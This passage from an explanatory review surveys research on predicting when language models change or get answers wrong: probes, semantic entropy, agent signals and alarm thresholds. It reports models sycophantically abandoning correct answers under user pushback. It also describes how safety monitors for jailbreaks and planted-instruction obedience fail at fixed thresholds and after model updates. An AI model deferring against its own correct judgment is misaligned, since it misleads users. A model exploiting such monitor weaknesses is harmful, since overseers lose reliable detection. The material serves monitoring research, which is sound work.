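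Some models also change back. Joy and Farhan sorted their five-turn health conversations by when the model first agreed to something unsafe. In 53% of them, this happened on the second turn, after the patient first applied pressure. About half of those stayed unsafe, and in the other half the model switched between safe and unsafe answers. An alarm that fired only after two or three changes would come too late for a patient who stopped at the second turn.

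How often the alarm fires therefore depends heavily on what it is supposed to predict. If 42.7% of answers would change under pressure, the sensitive alarm from the worked example would have a precision of 87% instead of 32%, but it would flag 44% of all answers. A user who saw a warning on nearly every other diagnosis would learn little from each warning. The 42.7% is an average over nine models, several of them small, after three turns of pressure on difficult cases, so ordinary use of a leading assistant should produce fewer reversals.

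### Uncertainty and deference

A model may reverse an answer under pressure from a user because it was already uncertain, in which case asking again might have changed the answer anyway. It may also defer to the user and abandon an answer that it would otherwise have repeated every time. To separate these causes, researchers have to measure how much the model's answers vary when the question is repeated without pressure.

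Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested how pushback affects the answers of eleven models, using about 760,000 replayed conversations. They first asked for 21 independent verdicts on each of 240 short moral scenarios. They then replayed the model's answer with a line of pushback added, and again without it. The difference between the results of the two versions is the effect of the pushback.

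The main comparisons included ten of the models. When a model was given a fairly confident opposing opinion, its reversal rate rose by about 40 percentage points more on scenarios where its own verdicts had been divided than on those where all 21 had agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the increase was 92 points on ten divided scenarios and 17.5 points on unanimous ones. But unanimous scenarios were far more common and accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that the opinion swayed most, so an alarm that fires only on divided scenarios would miss about half of the reversals the opinion caused in those models.

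The models also reacted differently to different kinds of pushback. When the user stated the opposite opinion, GPT-5-mini reversed 38.1 points more often than without the line. When the user mildly questioned its answer without offering another, the increase was only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Across the ten models, susceptibility to one kind of pushback barely predicted susceptibility to the other. Claude Opus 5's reversal rate barely changed under either. A developer who trains an alarm on replies to "Are you sure?" can't assume that it will recognise answers that change when the user states an opinion.

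The moral scenarios have no agreed right answer, so Huang and Zhang also tested six models on arithmetic. The models had to update two counters over several rounds and say whether the result was above a threshold. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under four of the six polite challenges, and 85% to 94% of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in without recalculating. Under the fairly confident opinion, it reversed its answer in 98% of its replies without visible working, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

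The system would therefore need to respond to the same flag differently for each model. Challenging Sonnet 4.6 on this task is a useful check, so the system could do it automatically and keep the second answer. Haiku 4.5's first answer is often better than its second, so the system should calculate the result some other way.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied which part of a user's message causes a model to reverse its answer. Small open models answered short factual questions, and the user then asked them to answer again, agreed, disagreed without explanation, or supplied a different answer. Supplying the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did. Supplying a plausible wrong answer made the models abandon many right ones. Disagreeing without explanation also made them abandon right answers, but rarely led them to correct wrong ones.

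The medical results are somewhat different. In Manoranjan and colleagues' study, a patient who voiced mild doubt without naming a disease changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who named one. This may be because a diagnosis leaves many alternatives open, so a model can switch to another one when the patient expresses doubt, while a model with only one candidate answer to a factual question may simply repeat it. Neither study tested this explanation.

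In both studies, whether an answer changes depends on the user as well as the model. An assistant may give two people the same diagnosis and then change it only for the one who argues. The alarm has to go off before it is clear whether the user will argue. Researchers have tried to predict reversals from a model's activations, with mixed results.

### How often an unstable answer is wrong

In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) directly measured the link between instability and error. They gave 130 prompts, five times each, to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and treated a model's most common answer to a prompt as its final one. The prompts included school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and instructions such as writing a sentence without digits.

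| | All five answers agreed | Some answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of prompt and model | 421 | 99 |
| Wrong final answers | 40 | 61 |
| Error rate | 9.5% | 61.6% |

Disagreement was thus a strong warning sign of error. Still, 38 of the 99 unstable answers were right, and 40 of the 101 errors were stable. An alarm that flagged every unstable answer and no others would have caught 60% of the errors, compared with 40% in the invented example. The error rate for unstable answers could be even higher in ordinary use, because a user normally sees one answer, not the most common of five.

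The link was strongest for following instructions, with an AUROC of 0.963, compared with 0.680 for mathematics and 0.656 for multiple-choice questions. Arana and colleagues scored the instruction tasks only as passed or failed, so any disagreement between answers meant that at least one had failed. Answers to open medical questions have no such simple test.

Arana and colleagues also tried a recheck, asking the model to reason step by step whenever its answers disagreed. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%. Rechecking every prompt this way raised it to 100% but used more tokens. To reach 100%, the recheck must have fixed all 101 errors, including the stable ones, without spoiling any right answers. That is much better than the rechecks in Theron's experiments, and it is hard to believe of the weaker models. Arana and colleagues caution that part of the gain may come from step-by-step reasoning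 in general rather than from choosing which answers to recheck.

Other tests found a larger share of stable errors. The *EarthRecord* results show how many wrong answers came from questions that a model got wrong on all three runs. Claude Opus 5.5 never got 20 questions right, which makes 60 wrong answers. On the 13 questions where its results were mixed, it gave 16 more. So 60 of its 76 wrong answers, or 79%, came from questions it always got wrong. The same calculation for four other models gives:

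| Model in *EarthRecord* | Questions with mixed results | Questions never right | Share of wrong answers from questions never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13 | 20 | 79% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11 | 31 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 15 | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83 | 50 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100 | 84 | 62% |

The models may have given three different wrong answers to some of the questions in the third column, and an instability alarm could still catch those errors. If they gave the same wrong answer each time to most of these questions, even a perfect alarm would miss more than half of the errors of every model in the table, except perhaps Sonnet 5.5, for which it would miss about half.

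Stable errors can recur across users and prompts. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several people ran GPT-4.1 on GPQA questions under different conditions. On 28% of the questions, each person's runs agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. A few of those questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options, since shuffling them changed some answers. An answer that stays the same when someone repeats the question can therefore still change if the options are reordered.

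Stable errors are hard to fix by asking again. Tran tested 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had already repeated once. Asking again up to the fifth turn fixed two of them, and starting a new chat fixed none. Telling the model the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing, but this method requires having the correct answer already.

Looking up evidence is more realistic. In tests on four models, a retrieved sentence that contained the correct answer fixed 67% to 76% of the persistent errors. A retrieved sentence without the correct answer fixed at most 16%, and in the worst case caused the model to change 70% of its right answers. For the cold remedy, a recheck should therefore retrieve the ingredient lists of both products, because a loosely related page about colds could do more harm than good.

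## Experiments on predicting answer changes from internal signals

He et al. tested directly whether signals inside a model can predict a reversal, but only on one small model. Other researchers have used internal signals to predict wrong answers, disagreement among repeated answers or erratic behaviour by AI agents. These are related to reversals, but a signal that predicts one of them well may still make a poor instability alarm.

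### Probes for a coming change of answer

He and colleagues trained their probes for Gemma 3 4B on its answers to MathQA problems. The model kept its answer more often than it changed it, so they selected equal numbers of changed and unchanged turns, which means guessing is right half the time. The table shows the probe's score at different depths of the 26-layer network.

| Challenge | Layer 0 | Early layers | Later layers |
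|---|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 0.50 | 0.89 by layer 3 | 0.88 to 0.89 |
| "You are wrong" | 0.50 | 0.58 by layer 5 | 0.51 to 0.55 |

It is unclear what these scores measure. According to the paper's method section, the researchers evaluated the probes by accuracy, but in the results they describe the scores as predicted probabilities of a change. If the scores are accuracies, the probe was right on 89% of turns under "Think again". If they are average probabilities, they don't show how often the probe wrongly predicted a change, which an alarm designer would need to know.

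Even on the favourable reading, the probe would be less precise in use, where stable turns far outnumber unstable ones. If the probe is equally accurate on both kinds of turn, it flags 89% of unstable turns and 11% of stable ones. In the balanced sample, 89% of its alarms are correct. In 1,000 turns of which 50 are unstable, it flags about 45 unstable turns and 105 stable ones, so its precision is 30%. At 55% accuracy, which is typical of the later layers under "You are wrong", precision would be 6%, barely above the 5% base rate.

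He and colleagues left "Are you sure?" out of the probe experiment because Gemma changed too few answers to provide enough training data. Yet it is probably the closest of the three challenges to what a doubtful user would type. A developer who wanted to predict these reversals would have to collect many more conversations and deal with a lower base rate.

The result for "You are wrong" may be weak because a model that changes its answer out of deference to a confident user, rather than uncertainty, may show little sign of it in advance. The experiment cannot confirm this, since it covers one model and one set of questions and has no error bars.

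The strong result for "Think again" also needs checking. The score plateaus by layer 3, so the probe may be relying on simple facts about the conversation, such as how many challenges the user has already sent or whether the model has already changed its answer. A probe is useful only if it predicts answer changes better than a rule based on those facts alone.

### Next-word probabilities over time

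Chen and colleagues use the probabilities of the most likely next tokens instead of activations. Some commercial services return these probabilities with the text. The method needs no training and very little computation, and it works on a single reply.

At each step t, the method takes the 50 likeliest tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. It then calculates two quantities. The entropy H_t is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it grows as more tokens compete:

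H_t = −Σ p_t(x) ln p_t(x)

The shift D_t measures how much the probabilities differ from those at the previous step. It compares both sets with their average, M:

D_t = ½ Σ p_t(x) ln(p_t(x) / M(x)) + ½ Σ p_{t−1}(x) ln(p_{t−1}(x) / M(x))

This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two sets are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they have no tokens in common. The instability at step t is a weighted sum of the two, and the score for the whole reply, S, is its highest value:

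I_t = D_t + λH_t and S = max I_t

Chen and colleagues set λ to 1. Suppose a model is writing "taking both is safe" about the two cold medicines, and only two words compete at each step:

| Candidates for the next word | D_t | H_t | I_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| "both" 90%, "them" 10% | – | 0.33 | – |
| "is" 90%, "would" 10% | 0.69 | 0.33 | 1.02 |
| "safe" 50%, "unsafe" 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

The score peaks at 1.39, on the word that decides the answer. D_t does not help locate this peak, because it is at its maximum in both rows. It is that high because successive words in a sentence have different candidates. If the same two candidate words had gone from 90–10 to 50–50, D_t would have been only 0.10.

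The same seems to happen with real models. For Llama-3.2-1B on 300 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test, the peak of the shift (D_t) alone predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.511, close to guessing. The peak of the entropy (H_t) alone reached 0.650, and the combined score reached 0.657. Entropy therefore accounts for nearly all of the combined score's predictive power, and a developer could probably drop the shift.

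Across two small models and several settings for random variation, the combined score had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.74 on those 300 problems. The highest figure has a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.83. On the full test of 1,319 problems, the AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.71 across six models with up to 8 billion parameters. For the same models on HotpotQA, where the answer depends on facts from several passages, it was between 0.57 and 0.68. All these figures are for predicting wrong answers, and it is still unknown whether the same score predicts reversals.

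The position of the peak matters as well as its height. Chen and colleagues sorted 100 replies from Llama-3.2-1B by where the highest instability occurred:

| Position of the peak | Share of replies | Share of these that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the reply | 57% | 46% |
| Second quarter | 29% | 35% |
| Second half | 14% | 14% |

The last row contains only 14 replies, two of them correct. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that wavers early still has time to settle on a sound method and carry it through to the answer, while one that wavers late does not. Their mathematical argument assumes that a correction takes a minimum number of further tokens, so it restates this explanation without testing it. They also found the pattern within the first 50 tokens, where the end of the reply is usually not so close. Accuracy was 54% when the peak within that window came early,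 47% when it came in the second quarter and 28% in the second half.

Another possible explanation is that the opening of a mathematical solution can be worded in many equally good ways, so a near tie there is often harmless. Later tokens include the numbers that determine the answer, so a near tie between two numbers is a sign that the answer could change.

Late peaks are a problem for an alarm because the user may have read most of the reply by then. An alarm that used only the first 50 tokens would act sooner but predict less accurately. Predictions from those tokens had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.65 on the full GSM8K test.

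The signal can even be stronger for right answers than for wrong ones. On 300 logical reasoning questions from the ReClor test, Llama-3.2-1B got only eight right, and the AUROC was 0.054. Nearly all the errors were stable, while the few right answers showed more instability, so an alarm using this signal would have flagged the right answers first. This is an extreme case, because the strict way of scoring short answers made right answers unusually scarce.

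With access to the model's weights, a developer can also calculate how easily a prediction could change. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, ask how far the model's final hidden state could move before the next-token probabilities change by more than a chosen amount, ε. Their estimate is:

δ = ε / ‖J‖

Here J is a table of how strongly each number in the hidden state affects each token's probability, and ‖J‖ is its overall size. A larger δ means a wider safety margin. In one example, a model correctly denies that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, with a probability of 98% and a δ of 4.47. After a misleading example in the prompt, it wrongly says that it is, with a probability of 85%, and δ falls to 1.90.

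An alarm that fired when δ was low would miss some of the most uncertain predictions. Across 309 varied prompts, δ was larger when the model spread its probability over more tokens, with a correlation of 0.95. When many tokens each have a small probability, a disturbance changes each of them only slightly, so δ is large even though a different token could easily become the most likely.

### Agreement in meaning across repeated answers

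Token probabilities reflect uncertainty about both the answer and its wording. A model may split probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" even when it has no uncertainty about the capital of France. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, a measure that removes the uncertainty about wording. It is calculated by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping those with the same meaning, and taking the entropy of the groups. Farquhar and colleagues developed this measure to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They present these as only a subset of a model's false statements.

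In the simplest version, the probability of each group is its share of the samples. If the groups have shares q₁, q₂ and so on, then:

semantic entropy = −(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + …)

Suppose the system asks five times about the two cold medicines. Five yeses give an entropy of 0, and three yeses and two noes give 0.97 bits. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) notes that five samples can give at most 2.32 bits, when all five differ in meaning. A question with only two possible answers cannot exceed 1 bit, so an alarm with a threshold of 1.2 bits, which might suit open questions, would never fire on the question about the cold medicines.

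Outsiders can use semantic entropy on closed models, but it typically requires five to ten extra answers per question and a second model to group the answers by meaning.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces sampling by stopping once the estimate of the entropy is good enough, which can happen early in easy cases. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the judging model with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and groups answers whose embeddings are close together.

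Other variants change how the method compares answers or what it asks. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes Kernel Language Entropy, which allows partial agreement. If one answer implies another but not the reverse, as "1 October 1998" implies "1998", the two count as partly linked instead of different. This should reduce false alarms like the one Farquhar and colleagues' strict rule produced for that date. VL-Uncertainty gradually alters the question and any accompanying image instead of repeating the same question, so it should be better at finding answers that depend on wording.

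Semantic entropy predicts errors much better on some sets of questions than on others. On the test set in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of only 0.595. A combination of 31 features, including semantic entropy and the stability of answers under paraphrase, reached 0.825 in its best run. On general-knowledge questions, semantic entropy alone has done as well as that combination.

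### Estimating semantic entropy from one run

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, found a way to avoid most of the sampling. They trained a probe to predict from a single run whether repeated answers would disagree. For each training question, they:

1. generated one answer and stored the model's activations
2. sampled ten more answers and calculated their semantic entropy
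3. labelled the question "high" or "low", using the cut-off that made each group as uniform as possible
4. fitted a linear probe to predict the label from the activations.

Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation to each answer. Training it doesn't require an answer key, because the labels come from disagreement among the model's own answers. A developer could therefore train a probe on questions like those its users ask, including questions whose answers nobody has checked.

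The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 across five open models and four sets of questions. They did only slightly worse when they used the activations from just before the first word of the reply.

The probes did very well on the biomedical set BioASQ, even when they read very early layers. Kossen and colleagues think this is because BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the form of the question. Such a probe would be of little use to someone who asks only yes-or-no questions about medicines.

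In a further experiment, researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions of semantic entropy also fell, although it had not been trained on questions with passages. This suggests that the probe can track changes in the model's semantic entropy even in a setting it wasn't trained on.

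Kossen and colleagues also compared the semantic entropy probes with probes trained on correctness at predicting wrong answers. The two kinds did about equally well on familiar types of question. On a set of questions that neither had seen in training, the semantic entropy probes scored 2 to 11 AUROC points higher on average, depending on the model and the length of the answers. This matters for an assistant because its users ask about many subjects. The advantage may arise because a model's uncertainty leaves similar traces across subjects, while a correctness probe learns which subjects the model is bad at.

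The training label also determines which failures an alarm can find. *LProp* (2026), a method for agents, trains its hidden-state reader to predict wrong answers instead of disagreement, so stable errors count as positive examples. For code, disagreement needs a different definition because two programs can look different and do the same thing. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) therefore groups programs by what they do before training its probes.

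None of these labels covers what happens when a user objects, so a semantic entropy probe would tend to miss the reversals that Huang and Zhang found on unanimous scenarios.

### Whether an agent has settled

An agent works through a task in many steps, such as searching, reading and deciding what to do next, so it can settle on a wrong approach long before it answers. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs of this in hidden states and reported an AUROC of up to 0.97. That figure does not measure the detection of wrong or unstable answers.

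Researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B 100 questions from HotpotQA and ran each one ten times. They recorded the hidden state at the end of the fourth step in each run and calculated the average cosine similarity over all pairs of runs. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Greater similarity went with less variation in the number of steps the agent took, with a correlation of −0.35. Two other models showed the same pattern.

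To turn this into a monitor, they trained a classifier to separate questions with steady runs from questions with variable ones. It scored 0.97 at separating the steadiest fifth of questions from the most variable fifth, with the 60% in between left out. When they instead split all the questions at the median, the same features scored 0.73, and the best set of features scored 0.85. The 0.97 score also required ten partial runs of every task. With three partial runs, it fell to 0.81 (confidence interval 0.68 to 0.94).

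Most importantly, the signal did not distinguish correct settled answers from wrong ones, so a system that trusted the agent whenever it was settled would have trusted both. The average similarity was 0.903 on 62 questions that the agent nearly always answered correctly, and 0.932 on 21 questions where it mostly repeated one answer and was nearly always wrong.

Similarity also didn't predict whether the ten runs gave the same answer (the correlation was −0.13 and could easily be due to chance). Two runs can take the same number of steps and reach different conclusions. So despite its name, "representational commitment" would be a poor basis for an alarm about unstable answers. It might still help a developer decide which tasks need more runs or more evidence.

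Even for that purpose, the overlap in retrieved text between runs was a simpler and better measure than the hidden states. Runs that retrieve the same documents tend to have similar hidden states and behave alike. The overlap had a correlation of −0.63 with variation in the number of steps, and once Mehta and Datta accounted for it, the hidden states added almost nothing. On hard questions, the hidden-state signal disappeared. A developer could compare the retrieved texts without access to the model's activations.

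Mehta and Datta also tried telling the agent to commit to a strategy. With this instruction, its runs were 28% less variable than with filler text of the same length, but accuracy did not improve. Training or instructing an agent to look settled may therefore make a monitor raise fewer alarms without making the agent more reliable.

*The cognitive companion* (2026) describes a monitor that saves computation by looking for deteriorating reasoning in the hidden states the model already produces during a single run. The tests were small and used philosophical reasoning tasks, so it is unclear whether the monitor would work on other tasks, such as coding, or with other models.

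### Compared with asking the model again

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) addresses whether a system needs internal signals if it can ask the question again. It compared the options on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using questions on general knowledge (TriviaQA), biomedical research (BioASQ) and medicine (MedicalQA). The table gives the average AUROC for predicting that an answer is wrong.

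| Signal | Extra answers needed | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy from repeated answers | 10 | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Probe trained on correctness | 0 | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |
| Probe trained on semantic entropy | 0 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| Probability of the answer's own tokens | 0 | 0.646 | 0.662 | 0.622 |

Asking again had the highest average on all three sets, but its lead over the best single-run signal was only 0.025 to 0.043. Differences of that size are uncertain with about 150 test questions per model and set, and the order varied between models. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, for example, the correctness probe scored 0.888 and semantic entropy scored 0.844. The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on the same type of question used in the test.

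Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero because all ten samples agreed, so repeating the question could not distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones. The correctness probe still gave many of the wrong answers a higher risk score, and combining the two signals raised the AUROC to 0.910. A developer who wants to catch wrong answers should therefore consider adding a correctness probe to an instability alarm, though the probe needs training questions with known answers.

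*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that the probability of the answer's own tokens could also catch some stable errors, because a model can repeat an answer to which it assigns a low probability. This is possible, but token probability was the weakest signal on two of Phillips and colleagues' three sets and nearly the weakest on the other. Every signal did worst on the medical questions, which the models answered correctly only 17% to 23% of the time.

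These comparisons are a little unfair to repeated questions, because they measure the prediction of errors and not of changed answers, which asking again reveals directly. If each new run has a chance d of giving a different answer, the chance that n new runs reveal at least one difference has the same form as the chance of a false alarm over n turns:

1 − (1 − d)^n

If an extra run has a 40% chance of giving a different answer, three extra runs reveal the instability 78% of the time, and ten almost always do. If the chance is 5%, even ten runs reveal it only 40% of the time. Repeating the question also produces the competing answer, which the system can check against a source, while a probe produces only a score.

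The system can test for reversals under pressure in the same way, by sending "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" itself and hiding the exchange from the user. He and colleagues switched off random variation, so a single hidden challenge with the same wording should have revealed the reversal their probe was designed to predict, and would have required only one more reply. The probe is useful only if that reply is too slow or too expensive. A hidden challenge is also limited, because a real user may object in different words or propose a different answer.

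The compute needed to ask a question repeatedly grows with the length of the answer, from a little for a yes or no to a lot for a model that reasons at length before it replies. The samples can run at the same time, but the user has to wait for them unless the system shows an answer that it may have to withdraw. A probe is fast enough to run on every turn, but it needs retraining when the model changes.

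A system could therefore use a probe to choose which answers to repeat. The sensitive alarm from the worked example flags 140 of 1,000 turns, so generating ten extra answers for each flagged turn would add 1,400 answers, compared with 10,000 if every turn were repeated. Repeated answers to a stable question usually agree, so this step would rule out most of the 95 false alarms before the user saw them. The system would still miss the five unstable turns that the probe did not flag. If He and colleagues' scores are accuracies, their probe comes close to the sensitive alarm's error rates under "Think again", but under "You are wrong" it would flag turns almost at random.

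## Tests of internal monitors at a fixed alarm threshold

An AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks cases, but an alarm has to divide them at one threshold. To test an alarm, researchers fix the threshold on one set of cases and then count the alarms on another. The monitors they have tested this way mostly look for risky requests, refusals or unsafe actions by AI agents. None looks for unstable answers, so their detection rates don't show how many unstable answers an alarm would catch. But an instability alarm would probably have the same threshold problems, because it would also compare a score with a fixed number.

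### High AUROC, few detections

Gao built monitors to recognise high-stakes requests and to predict whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, whether an agent would obey instructions planted in text it had read, and whether an agent would fail a task in a web browser. Gao trained each monitor on one group of cases and used a second group to set thresholds meant to hold false alarms to 5% or 10%. Gao then counted the alarms on a third group without changing the monitors or thresholds.

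| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | False alarms, 5% threshold | Caught, 5% threshold | False alarms, 10% threshold | Caught, 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| Obeying planted instructions (average activations) | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Obeying planted instructions (last-token activations) | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
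| Obeying planted instructions (text and activations) | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
| Failed browser tasks | 0.874 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

The monitor that averaged the agent's activations had an AUROC of 0.922, yet at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. This can happen because the AUROC compares unsafe cases with all the safe ones, while detection at a strict threshold depends on how unsafe cases compare with the few highest-scoring safe ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that 7.8% of safe cases score higher than every unsafe case and the other 92.2% score lower than every unsafe case. The AUROC is then exactly 0.922, but a threshold that only 5% of safe cases exceed lies above all the unsafe cases, so the alarm catches none of them.

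The real result is less clear-cut than the example. The AUROC of 0.922 is for single attempts by the agent, while each of the 38 cases covers up to ten attempts at the same task. There were also only 38 cases, two fewer than Gao had planned, so the true detection rate could be as high as about 9%.

The monitors for high-stakes requests and refusals did much better. If 5% of turns were unstable, an instability alarm with their error rates at the 5% threshold would have a precision of 84% or 61%, depending on the monitor, compared with 76% for the strict alarm in the worked example. With the error rates of the two agent monitors that had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%, precision would be only 13%.

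Reading activations also helped most in those two settings. At the 5% threshold, a text-only monitor caught 38% of high-stakes requests and 61% of refusals. Adding activations raised those rates to 64% and 72%. Activations did not improve detection of planted instructions. At the 10% threshold, the text-only monitor caught the same 22 cases as the one that used both.

The agent results depended heavily on how many attempts Gao counted per case. An agent may retry a task, so Gao counted an alarm on any safe attempt as a false alarm for the whole case. At the 5% threshold, the text-only monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases with one attempt per case, but only 2 of 38 with ten. An instability alarm tested on single turns may therefore catch less when the false-alarm limit applies to whole conversations, because false alarms accumulate across turns.

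False alarm rates can also differ widely between groups of users, even when the overall rate is low. At the 5% threshold, the text-only monitor raised false alarms in 2 of 75 safe cases. Both involved the workplace chat program Slack, where the rate was 14%. An instability alarm could likewise stay within its overall limit but raise frequent false alarms on questions about medicines.

A developer who picks the monitor with the higher AUROC may pick the worse alarm. Gao retrained the refusal monitor, concentrating on the highest-scoring safe requests. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. Gao ran this exploratory test after seeing the earlier results, and a version for the 5% threshold made detection worse.

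### How many calibration cases a limit needs

Gao set no threshold for the browser agent because only 23 safe cases were available for calibration. By the calculation given earlier, a 5% limit needs at least 59 independent negative cases, which for an instability alarm are stable ones. With fewer, there is more than a 5% chance that even the highest of their scores is too low a threshold. For any limit α and confidence 1 − δ, the minimum number of cases m is given by:

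m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Even a 10% limit on false alarms needs 29 cases. With only 23, there is a 31% chance that the highest score is too low to meet a 5% limit. The browser monitor raised no false alarms because it had no threshold, and Gao rightly does not count this as a success.

More than 59 cases are better, because the highest of 59 scores is usually a very strict threshold. On average, only 1 in 60 new stable cases (1.7%) exceeds it, so a developer who would accept a 5% false alarm rate misses unstable cases that a lower threshold would catch. By the same reasoning, 93 cases make it safe to use the second-highest score, and 124 the third-highest. Gao had 69 calibration cases for high-stakes requests and had to use the highest score, which helps explain why the false alarm rate was only 0.7%. For refusals, Gao had 372 cases, enough to use the twelfth-highest score.

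Some methods need fewer cases because they give a weaker guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes thresholds that keep errors within a limit either on average or with high probability. To keep false alarms to 5% on average, a developer can set the threshold at the highest score from 19 stable cases, because a new stable case is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. But a threshold set from one sample of 19 has a 38% chance of raising false alarms on more than 5% of stable cases. A developer who keeps one threshold for months needs the high-probability guarantee.

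The cases must also be independent. If the limit applies to conversations, 59 turns from six conversations count as six cases. Because all 59 cases are stable, they give no information about how many unstable ones the alarm will catch.

### When users' questions differ from the test questions

The calculation assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. The cases with planted instructions evidently didn't, because Gao used different tasks for calibration and testing. The monitor that read the last token's activations raised false alarms in 14 of 75 safe cases at the 10% threshold. If the two sets of tasks had been alike, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%.

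Real users' messages can differ even more from the tidy examples in research datasets. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They set thresholds to give false alarms on 5% of harmless instructions from a curated dataset. On harmless messages from real chatbot users, one detector's false alarm rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across the four models it monitored. Setting the threshold on real users' messages controlled false alarms better.

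A calibration test with no false alarms can be misleading. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a guardrail that compares texts instead of reading activations raised no false alarms on 192 harmless replies during calibration. At the same threshold, on new types of request and source document, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from another. The strict threshold also reduced detections in the first model's replies from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

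A calibration method is safer if it sets a threshold only when the data can support one. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) compares ways of calibrating probes that predict when a robot will fail. One method always returns a threshold, but it met its false alarm target in only 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks and at most 21% on unfamiliar ones. The paper recommends a method that returns no threshold when the data cannot support the target. This method met its targets far more often on unfamiliar tasks, though the change of task could still make it miss them.

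### When the developer updates the model

A threshold can also fail while the questions stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with an updated version but kept the same probes and thresholds. They note that Google has used probes against misuse in Gemini, but they tested only public models with up to 9 billion parameters.

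In the worst case, the update was from the base version of Mistral-7B to the instruction-tuned version. The false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The probe also caught more harmful prompts, 79% instead of 40%. If 5% of all prompts were harmful, precision would still have fallen from 67% to 22%.

A monitor can also start missing more harmful prompts after a model update, which is harder for users to notice than extra false alarms. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, false alarms fell by about 95%, but the probe caught only 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.978 to 0.973. A developer who watched only for complaints about false alarms would have concluded that the monitor had improved.

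Shire and Kim ran 18 tests on 16 updates. The first nine tests mostly covered updates that turned a basic model into one that follows instructions, and the false positive rate at least doubled in eight of them. The other nine mostly covered updates to models that already followed instructions. The rate at least doubled in two of these and fell by at least half in one. The two groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the type of update may not explain the difference in results.

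Four of the updates replaced a finished chat model with its successor, as updates to an assistant usually do. One was the Mistral update after which the probe almost stopped raising alarms. Another roughly doubled the false positive rate. The other two, and four later training steps on two other models, barely changed it. An update therefore doesn't always make the threshold unreliable, but the AUROC doesn't show when it does.

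#### How the scores move

An update changes the activations that the probe reads, so the scores of all prompts can shift together while the threshold stays the same. In an invented example, the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful prompts follow a bell curve with the same spread but an average of 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts.

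| Change in the scores | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 9% | 95% |
| All scores grow by 30%, then rise by 1 | 15% | 98% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.04% | 37% |

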